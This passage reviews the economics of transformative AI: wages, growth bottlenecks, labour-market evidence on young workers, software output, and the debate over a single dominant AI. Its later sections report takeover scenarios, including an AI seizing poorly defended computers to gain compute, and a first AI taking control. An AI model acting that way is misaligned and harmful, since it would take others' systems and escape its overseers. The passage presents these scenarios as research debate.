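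He and Smith make different assumptions about which input limits the supply of AI. If it is something only AI needs, such as chip factories, compute can be expensive while food and housing stay cheap, and people can live well on work that isn't worth using compute for. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. If the limit is land or energy, the owners of AI bid against everyone else for what people need to live. Smith compares this to the way cars replaced horses by making better use of city land and their owners' time.

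He made the condition more explicit when he reposted the essay in 2026, writing that his argument works only if some limit applies to AI and not to people. He now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Barnett stresses that people could live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity even if their wages couldn't support them.

### How fast the economy could grow

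The case for very rapid growth also depends on the ability to copy workers. In Epoch AI's summary, the size of the workforce limits growth, and nobody can double the human population in a year, but companies can double their stock of AI chips that quickly. OpenAI's annual spending on compute rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for such growth in 2023.

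Suppose the 7 million AI workers in Epoch AI's estimate could do any job and doubled in number every year. In the first year they would add only 0.2% to the world's combined human and AI workforce. After nine years there would be 3.6 billion of them, about as many as there are human workers now, and the ninth year's doubling would have expanded the combined workforce by a third. If buildings and machines kept up, output would grow at a similar rate. The effect could therefore be hard to see until shortly before it became very large.

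Under the assumptions in Hanson's 2001 article, a whole economy with ordinary computers grows 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 years. When machines can replace human labour and their price halves every two years, growth rises to 45% and the economy doubles every 18 months. If jobs that only humans could do accounted for 5% of output, growth would be slower, but the economy would still double every 27 months. Wages would then rise almost as fast as output, because demand for those jobs would grow with the economy while the number of people hardly changed.

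That result depends on how the formula combines inputs. In Hanson's equations, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of another, so a fixed supply of human labour never stops growth. Many production processes allow less substitution. The economist Charles Jones is closely associated with the weak links argument, which holds that the slowest essential task holds back the rest.

Take an economy with two tasks, designing medicines and testing them on patients. Let x be the amount of design and y the amount of testing, and let

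output = 2 ÷ (1/x + 1/y)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much design raises it to 1.82, and a million times as much raises it to just under 2. Ten times as much of both raises it to 10. When design alone doubles every year, output grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 11% in the third, so a doubling workforce in this case produces only a short burst of growth.

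Some bottlenecks are physical or legal. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, whether a thousand or a million copies designed the drug. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a chapter in which Ben Jones names physical experiments, regulatory approval and adoption by people as limits on how quickly AI could accelerate innovation. Jones also finds that AI able to do a wide range of research tasks would help more than AI that is superhuman at only a few.

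Weak links delay growth but don't necessarily prevent it. People who no longer design medicines can learn to test them, and doubling the testing doubles the example economy's maximum output. A high price for testing also gives companies a strong reason to automate it. Restrepo concludes that companies would eventually automate every bottleneck, after which output would grow as fast as compute. Using some of that compute for science would raise growth further, from 20% to 30% a year in one version of his model where new ideas get moderately harder to find. He doesn't expect growth to accelerate without limit, because the growth of compute would have to accelerate without limit too.

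Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* considers an intermediate possibility, in which growth looks explosive for a time and then slows as land or energy runs short. How long the fast period lasts depends largely on work that the Remote Labor Index and similar tests leave out, such as building power stations or getting them approved. Better scores on computer-based projects are therefore weak evidence about growth in the whole economy.

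### Why wages could rise first and fall later

A weak link slows the economy but raises the pay of the people who do that work. When design increased tenfold in the example, the testers' share of output rose from half to 91% and output itself grew, so the same testers earned 3.3 times as much. Automation raises the pay of people whose work is still needed, but they lose that advantage once their own work is automated.

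Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build this into a model of the whole economy. They break jobs into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing each task requires. Automation advances from the simplest tasks to the most complex. Capital, including computers, can do the automated tasks, people can do any task, and the economy needs every task done.

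The table applies their basic equations to an economy with one unit of labour, using the same kind of formula as the medicine example. A wage of 1 is what people earn with no automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Output with 3 units of capital | Wage with 3 units | Output with 9 units of capital | Wage with 9 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
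| 50% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

With 3 units of capital, wages more than double by the time half the tasks are automated, because people can concentrate on what only they can do. By the time 75% are automated, so few tasks require people that labour is no longer scarce. Some workers go back to tasks that machines can also do, and everyone earns what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Wages fall back to 1, even though a quarter of all tasks still need a person.

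More capital postpones the fall. With 9 units, the wage at 75% automation is 4 instead of 1, because there is enough equipment to keep people busy on the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that wages may fall if automation goes too fast, even if it never reaches every task. Once automation reaches every task, extra capital no longer raises the wage, which is 1 in both columns of the table.

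The authors simulate four futures:

- In the first, the most complex tasks always stay out of reach, and wages rise indefinitely at roughly the pace of the past century.
- In the second, automation reaches every task within 20 years, and wages collapse as it nears the end.
- The third has the same ending, but within five years. Growth in the two AGI scenarios is up to ten times as fast as in the first.
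- In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of work, perhaps most office tasks, and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

The fourth fits the uneven abilities of current AI best, and its path for wages is close to an older result from Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017). They assumed that robots replace labour more easily than other machines do, and that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their main version, real wages fall before they rise, and the recovery can take generations.

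This collapse in wages is consistent with Restrepo's finding that total wages don't fall below their level before AGI, because he starts from an economy with no automation at all. That economy is the first row of the table, and wages never drop below their level there. People today are further down the table, since they already work with a great deal of software and machinery. They could lose much of what they have gained from automation so far, and both results would still hold.

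Restrepo also describes how the change would affect workers' pay. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, companies automate each task only when they have chips to spare, and total wages rise smoothly, with temporary declines for some skills. If chips are plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can replace people immediately. Workers whose last protected task is automated then take a sudden pay cut, while others temporarily earn a premium. Demand for chips exceeded supply in late 2026, which makes the gradual change more likely for now, though a large drop in the number of tokens per task would make the sudden one more likely.

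### Who would receive the income

In a simple example, ten people together produce $1,000, of which $600 is wages. AGI raises their output to $10,000 and leaves total wages at $600. If one of them owns all the compute and other capital, the other nine live on $60 each. If they own it equally, each has $1,000. Ownership accounts for the whole difference, since the technology and wages are the same in both cases.

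The owners of chips and of the models that run on them would probably benefit first. Korinek and Suh find that compute could earn very high returns early on. Once enough of it exists, it would earn no more than other capital, but that could take a long time. Countries that import AI may do worse than those that sell it. Agrawal and colleagues summarize a chapter by Athey and Morton in which workers in importing countries lose jobs to AI and purchasing power to the foreign monopoly that sells it.

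Governments would also raise little from taxing wages, because wages would be a tiny part of income. Restrepo mentions two ways to share the income from compute. One is a universal income, which would leave the ownership of compute unchanged and pay everyone out of taxes on the gains. People could spend the money as they liked, but they would depend on future governments to keep paying it. The other is to treat compute as a public resource, like land or minerals, and distribute what it earns. That would give citizens a more direct claim to the income, but the state would have to decide how much compute to build and who could use it.

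Hanson preferred to spread ownership before cheap copies arrived. In 1994 he suggested that people trade part of their future wages for shares in investment funds, so that they would gain from the copies as owners while losing as workers. This plan needs little from the state, but it helps least those who have nothing to invest and whose future wages investors already doubt. If voters demanded more, he thought taxing copies and compensating the losers would be better than banning copies, though he doubted politicians would identify the losers correctly.

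Other proposals would protect wages directly. Korinek and Suh show that reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, could keep labour scarce enough for wages to grow even after full automation became possible. Slowing automation could also benefit workers considerably, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output, including some that a government might have taxed and redistributed.

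## Checking the forecast against jobs and output

If firms could already rent copies of an AI in place of employees, some would have done so, and payroll records would show it. Take a software company whose 100 developers ship 100 new features a year. If AI replaced some of them, the company might ship the same 100 features with 60 developers. Hiring would probably fall first, because leaving a vacancy open is easier than dismissing someone, and experienced staff would lose their jobs later. If AI only made developers more productive, the company might ship 130 features with the same 100 people, or hire more because each one brought in more money. If it had barely started using AI, neither the number of developers nor the number of features would change much.

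A fall in junior hiring could be an early sign that AI is replacing workers, but a weak economy would also cause one. Output rises faster than headcount whenever a useful tool spreads, so that pattern doesn't show replacement by itself either. The clearest sign would be firms employing fewer experienced people in jobs that AI can do while maintaining their output.

National totals are too coarse to test this yet, because OpenAI's estimated 7 million AI workers would have been a tiny share of the world's workforce even if each had taken a person's job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, national studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and overall employment. Researchers have therefore concentrated on young people starting office jobs, who would probably be affected first.

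### The employment gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

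Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment grew 6% across the whole sample and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no widespread displacement.

The 19% measures the fall in employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If 100 people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second, employment becomes 90 and 110. That is a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell only 2%, while employment grew in every older age group.

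The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs didn't become more likely to leave, as they would have if firms were dismissing them to replace them with AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly had Anthropic's Claude do the task for them rather than help them with it. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI played a part, although Anthropic, which sells Claude, supplied the classification.

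Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether some of those differences could explain the result. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Difference between occupations allowed for | Remaining gap in growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
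| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, not statistically significant |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and there are two possible explanations. The pandemic may have left graduates less prepared for work, which would have nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect.

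The gap is also much larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll records and about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% shouldn't be applied to the whole economy. Government employment records do support the direction of the result. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because of fewer hires.

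### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to look for a rise in unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Fairlie and Wu chose summer because graduate unemployment is highest then, and 2026 because AI use at work might finally have been common enough to have an effect.

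TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring* reports no spike in recent graduates' unemployment rate compared with earlier summers since 2022, when it averaged between 6.3% and 7.8%. Recent graduates also didn't do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

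This result is consistent with the payroll gap. A graduate who can't find a junior programming job and becomes a sales assistant widens the gap without being unemployed. The gap also widened gradually, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, so one more year needn't produce a spike in unemployment. With many of those affected taking other work, the extra unemployment could easily be smaller than the usual variation between summers.

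Graduates may also be the wrong group to watch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a clearer gap in occupations with few graduates than in those with many. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that the decline in exposed jobs was among young workers without degrees. If AI is hurting both graduates and non-graduates, comparing them will hide some of the damage. EPI's *Class of 2026* has this problem, because it treats rising unemployment in both groups as a sign that AI isn't the cause. Fairlie and Wu's comparisons with older graduates and earlier summers avoid it, so a large effect on graduates by mid-2026 is still unlikely.

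### Remote work as a rival explanation

A firm whose staff work from home may avoid hiring beginners for reasons unrelated to AI, because beginners need more supervision and learn more slowly when they can't sit beside a colleague. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies of AI have wrongly attributed some of this effect to AI, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Ranking occupations by how well they suit remote work and by how much AI can help with them gives a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

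They examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they tested AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

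The timing is also evidence against AI as the cause. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that the junior share of hires was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

However, the payroll gap falls only from 17.9 points to 15.2 after the same allowance for remote work. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks mostly can't work from home, but AI can do much of their work. Even among jobs that mostly can't be done from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. Deming's point about timing explains the start of the decline better than its continuation, since the gap was still widening in 2026.

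The two studies may have reached different results because they used different data and methods. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and defined junior workers by position and work history, while the payroll study defined them by age. Lambert and Schindler also measured the balance between junior and senior hires, which wouldn't change if a firm cut both equally.

Remote work and AI could both be causes, and separating them may be partly artificial because firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI. Remote work may have prepared some jobs for automation. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects from AI. In November 2026, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* still described the evidence on junior workers as contested.

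### More code, but not much more software

AI's effect on output should show up sooner in software development than in most work, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

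Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

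The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request got larger. But the estimated effect took time to grow, from about 1.5-fold after three months of using AI to twofold after nine. Better models may explain part of that rise. If practice explains the rest, these tools differ from a drop-in worker, which employers shouldn't need months to learn to use.

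The workforce showed no sign of shrinking either. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so the number of people submitting them must have grown by about half. Some were managers who had previously written little code, so the increase doesn't prove that the company hired more engineers.

The extra work accumulated at the review stage. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on a smaller share of the changes, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The rate at which developers reverted changes stayed flat, which is some reassurance about quality, but that rate wouldn't reflect faults that nobody had noticed yet.

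In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked later stages of the work, closer to delivery to the customer. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

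| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Some of this drop reflects what each row counts. AI can write many lines of code without doing proportionally more useful work, and one release may contain more improvements than another. But people also have to decide what to build, check that the parts fit together and take responsibility for releasing the result. If AI speeds up only the coding, unfinished work builds up at those stages.

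Demirer and colleagues measure this limit with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage. If x is the amount of code, y is the amount of human checking, and both matter equally, then

output = ((x⁻³ + y⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The medicine example in the discussion of growth used an elasticity of 0.5, at which the slow task capped output at double its starting level. Software appears to have a tighter bottleneck, at least with the tools available up to early 2026.

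The added releases may not reach many users. More new apps appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase there or on SourceForge, an older download site. A growing share of new apps never gained even a modest number of users. These apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps got better. The study leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, which can be useful without competing for attention.

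### How widely firms use AI

In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. Such low use can't easily explain the drop in hiring that Tucker reports, which began immediately after ChatGPT's release. Firms might have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but the employment figures can't show whether that was the reason.

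The Census Bureau first asked about AI used to produce goods or services, then broadened the question to any business function, so its newer figures can't be compared directly with the 3.7%. Both versions also count a firm that uses AI once every two weeks the same as one that has reorganized around it. Surveys of individual workers give much higher figures, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite some from 2024 and 2025 in which nearly half of American workers used AI.

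Spending is a better guide to how much work people give to AI, and it has been rising fast. TechRadar reported that firms' median monthly AI spending per employee had doubled since the end of 2025. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is only about 7% of the roughly $12,000 a month that an engineer on $75 an hour earns. Low spending doesn't rule out replacement, since the forecast is that copies will be cheap, but this company was paying for Claude Code for developers it still employed. OpenAI also publishes labour studies, but its findings need independent confirmation because it sells AI to the employers and workers it writes about.

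### Figures that would separate replacement from slow adoption

Slow adoption and replacement can look the same in national figures, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI keeps its staff in either case. It is more useful to compare firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that use little of it. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how often the figures are published and how long the effects above took to emerge.

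| Figure | If AI is replacing people | If AI mainly helps them | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs for experienced workers in exposed occupations | Fall behind other jobs | Keep pace or grow | About a year of monthly payroll data |
| Departures from exposed jobs | Rise | Stay low, even if hiring slows | About a year |
| Human checking per accepted result | Falls towards what a colleague's work needs | Stays high or grows | Six months to a year inside a firm |
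| Finished products per employee at heavy users | Rise while headcount falls | Rise while headcount holds | One to two years |
| Firms reporting higher profit from AI | Increase as agents spread | Lag well behind the spread of agents | Two or three annual surveys |

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew about 10% from late 2022 to mid-2026, and departures fell, so the first two figures didn't show replacement.

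Researchers can't yet use ADP's records to make the comparison between firms, because ADP removes the firms' names. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people used Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. This is consistent with AI replacing workers, but those states may also have more of the technology firms that cut hiring for other reasons. The American Community Survey will be slow to provide confirmation. Its 2024 results were still the newest available for the August 2026 study, so a change that began in late 2026 might not be clear in the survey until 2028.

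## Weighing the case for a single dominant system

The employment figures all come from a period when several companies were renting out similar models. People who expect a single dominant system can accept every figure, because they think one AI project will eventually improve so quickly that the earlier market will be a poor guide to what follows.

### How one project could outrun the rest

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, the economist who studied uploads, argued about this on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a public debate they held in 2011. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's abilities.

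Yudkowsky imagined a small team that adds a few deep insights of its own to published research, then works in a basement until its AI can rewrite its own program. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Human intelligence is far from any physical limit. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, computer chips perform billions of operations in that time, and evolution is a poor designer.
2. At some point an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. Yudkowsky expects this to happen by the time it could write its own textbook on the subject, and probably well before.
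3. Each improvement helps the AI find the next one, and the returns don't run out until well past human level.
4. The gains stay inside the project. He compared AI projects to species, which share genes among their own members but not with each other.
5. All this happens faster than anyone else can respond, so the project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world.

The fifth step allows for a rise that takes longer than a week, though critics often assumed otherwise. Yudkowsky thought a two-year rise would lead to the same result.

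In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky defended the third step by comparing a bond that pays a fixed income with one whose income the owner reinvests. The owner's wealth grows linearly in the first case and exponentially in the second. When an AI's output goes back into improving the AI, he argued, progress should either die out or explode, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

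A reader called this a false choice, and a slightly more general equation supports the objection. Let y be the AI's ability, m the basic pace of improvement, and p the strength of the feedback from ability to further improvement:

dy/dt = m × y^p

The table starts with an ability of 1 and sets m at 1 per year.

| Strength of feedback (p) | Ability after 1 year | Ability after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
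| 0 (none) | 2 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 36 |
| 1 (reinvested bond) | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | No finite value after year 2 |

If p is anywhere between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing without exploding, so gradual progress doesn't depend on a coincidence. Even if p is 1, ability could double only every 20 years if m is small. Yudkowsky replied that most possible speeds are either much too slow or much too fast for people to follow. But another reader pointed out that an AI starts out on a human timescale, because people do the early research and build the parts.

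Yudkowsky also described how a slow project could suddenly speed up. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need 50 years to make the improvements it has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents itself out as a worker and uses the earnings to rent a much larger cloud. If 10,000 times as much computing makes it ten times as fast, the 50 years become five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware.

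He also didn't think that many ordinary minds could match one very large one. Four chimpanzees can't do what one human can, and a thousand scientists who split a field's papers among themselves don't equal one mind that has read them all. If he is right, a provider might do better to run one exceptional system on its chips than a million adequate workers.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the usual terms for the outcome. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if it could defeat or absorb all its competitors, and it could use that advantage to establish a singleton. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, uses a rough formula from the same book:

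rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve further. If effort doubles while difficulty triples, progress slows by a third. Yudkowsky's argument requires effort to grow faster than difficulty inside a single project.

The speed of AI progress also affects how many people have a say in what happens. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whoever has the first AI after a sudden jump controls the process, whereas ordinary political and economic competition decides most of the outcome if progress is gradual.

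### A few large insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor to back UberTool, an imaginary company that makes tools for improving its own tools. UberTool plans to keep its best work secret until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries.

The closest real case Hanson knew of a team pulling ahead by improving its own tools was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else with a powerful invention, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

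Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools didn't help his researchers enough in building better ones. The researchers had better screens and keyboards but the same brains as before, whereas an AI doing research would be improving its own intelligence.

Hanson also found the required growth implausible. The world has close to ten billion people, so an AI able to take it over would need to be roughly ten billion times as productive as one person, and it would start out much less productive than one person. He estimated the total increase at more than 20 powers of ten, which would mean doubling about every two and a half hours if it happened in a week. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might take years to reach the critical point and would then need to grow by only two to six powers of ten to develop advanced nanotechnology, with more growth afterwards.

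Hanson also argued from history. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but early farmers accounted for only about half of the later farming population, because their neighbours copied them and intermarried with them. The places that industrialized first gained even less of a lead, because they depended on trade and others could learn their methods. Hanson still thought Yudkowsky's scenario was possible and was glad someone was working on it.

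In one post, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The table applies five of these factors to the language-model industry in late 2026.

| Factor | Effect on the leader's advantage | Language models in late 2026 |
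|---|---|---|
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Increases it | Simple core method, improved over many years |
| Competitors differ in resources | Increases it | Very few can afford the largest training runs |
| A project's output speeds up its own work | Increases it | AI speeds up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold, on METR's estimate |
| Rivals can learn what the leader did | Reduces it | Open-weight models are a few months to a year behind |
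| Firms need each other's products | Reduces it | Developers depend on outside chips, electricity and customers |

So far, Hanson has been right that knowledge would leak and that developers would need the wider economy. Yudkowsky has been right that AI projects wouldn't buy much of their systems' knowledge from each other. Each leading developer trains its own model, and one general model now does work that would once have needed many separate programs.

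One reader of *Hard Takeoff* predicted the workings of these models more accurately than either of them did. He guessed that a real AI's code would be short and already well optimized, and that most of the "mind" would be a vast set of learned numbers. That describes a language model fairly accurately. This design also weakens the basement scenario, because such an AI can't get much better just by editing its code. It needs new training, which for now takes huge numbers of chips.

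### General ability as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that AI would speed up AI research but didn't expect one self-improving agent to do it. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, each service is a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Developing new services is also a service, so if a customer needs something nobody offers, AI systems can build and test it under human direction. The set of services could eventually grow to cover everything a superintelligent agent could do, without any one program having all the abilities.

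Drexler also argued that such a system needn't behave like one agent, even if every part of it does. A standard example from voting theory shows why. Three services choose among plans A, B and C by majority vote. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service has consistent preferences, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so the group can't be described as pursuing a single goal.

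He thought unified agents would add little value because customers pay for services, and an agent would need the same abilities to provide them. Packing those abilities into one program makes its workings harder to see. It also rules out having some providers compete to propose solutions while others look for faults. He expected the world to have services at least as capable as self-modifying agents by the time such agents became easy to build.

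The obvious objection is that customers often want to hand over a goal rather than a list of tasks. A shop owner who wants more sales could order market research, choose a strategy, order the advertising and watch for signs that it isn't working. But dividing up and supervising the work takes human attention, which becomes more expensive relative to the work itself when AI copies are cheap. An agent that accepts the instruction "increase sales" saves the owner most of that effort.

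Drexler argued that competition gives people little reason to let AI make their strategic decisions, since they can get good advice quickly and decide for themselves. That may be true of governments and large companies, but developers now sell agents for long, loosely specified projects, and Mollick could use a single instruction to tell one to start a business. After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that developers would probably build them, but he still knew of no convincing argument that they were more valuable or safer than services.

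But open-ended agents are not a single dominant system. The shop owner's agent works for her, on her budget, and another shop can hire one just like it.

### One foundation model for every task

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that the report's main omission was the foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

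Barnett got the impression from the report that developers would train a separate model for each task, though he said Drexler might not have intended this. They would start with the tasks that needed the least computing and work up to those that needed the most. Automation would spread gradually and at some point begin to speed up AI research too. Training from scratch every time might have made sense when training took little computing, but it would be very wasteful once a good model took 10^25 FLOP to train.

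He gave an example with invented costs. Suppose that automating any one task, such as translation, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. Companies would start with the most profitable tasks and reach the others only as the economy grew. Suppose instead that creating general intelligence costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Separate model for each task | One foundation model, then adapted |
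|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

Automating the first task costs the same either way, but the second costs $1 trillion with a separate model and $1 billion with a foundation model. If automating each task were worth $20 billion, nobody would train separate models. A foundation model would pay for itself once it covered 53 tasks, and after that every task worth more than $1 billion would be worth automating. The economy could therefore go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything.

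Barnett acknowledged that generality comes in degrees, since GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He guessed that going from automating a few valuable tasks to automating nearly everything would require five to ten orders of magnitude more training compute. At the low end of that estimate, he expected a fast takeoff as the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it, in which world output doubles in a single year without first having doubled over a four-year period.

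Barnett's revision keeps Drexler's many specialized workers but has developers make them by adapting general models. A general model costs more to run than a small one, so developers compress it as far as they can once they have adapted it to a task. A model that translates can be much smaller than one that works as a chief executive, which may benefit from all the generality available. Most of these workers come from a few foundation models, because few companies can afford to train one. Barnett thought a developer using a hundredth of the leader's training compute would have almost no customers.

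A few companies would therefore supply millions of workers. A fault in one foundation model could spread to all the workers derived from it, though Barnett thought having so few developers might make AI easier to control.

The rise of a few large developers with general models supports Barnett's argument, but a sudden jump in automation has been less obvious. Mertens and colleagues found gradual improvement across many tasks at once, which suggests that models are general but that their effects don't arrive suddenly. Adapting a model to each job also means paying to connect it to a firm's records and check its work. If half of Barnett's $1 trillion went to the general model and adapting it to each task took another $500 billion, automating ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion, and companies would again have to automate them a few at a time.

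### A type of AI that needs little computing

High training costs concentrate AI in a few large companies, but they also prevent anyone from building a dominant system in a basement. Steven Byrnes expects a different type of AI to remove that barrier. He doesn't believe language models will ever be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that another method exists. Its outer layer, the cortex, has a fairly uniform structure, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome. With this same basic design, humans learned farming, science and computing, though evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that language models lack and researchers haven't yet found.

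He guesses that an AI using this method could be trained to human level and run on about one gaming graphics card, and that training might take a couple of weeks. Once the method did anything impressive, he thinks it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, over zero to two calendar years, to become superintelligent. The AI would be useful but not yet superintelligent for so short a time that its developers might never rent it out.

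Copies are cheaper in this scenario than in any other forecast here. Byrnes thinks the world may already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs by the time the method arrives. But customers won't be able to buy them if the first successful AI takes control before anyone can sell them.

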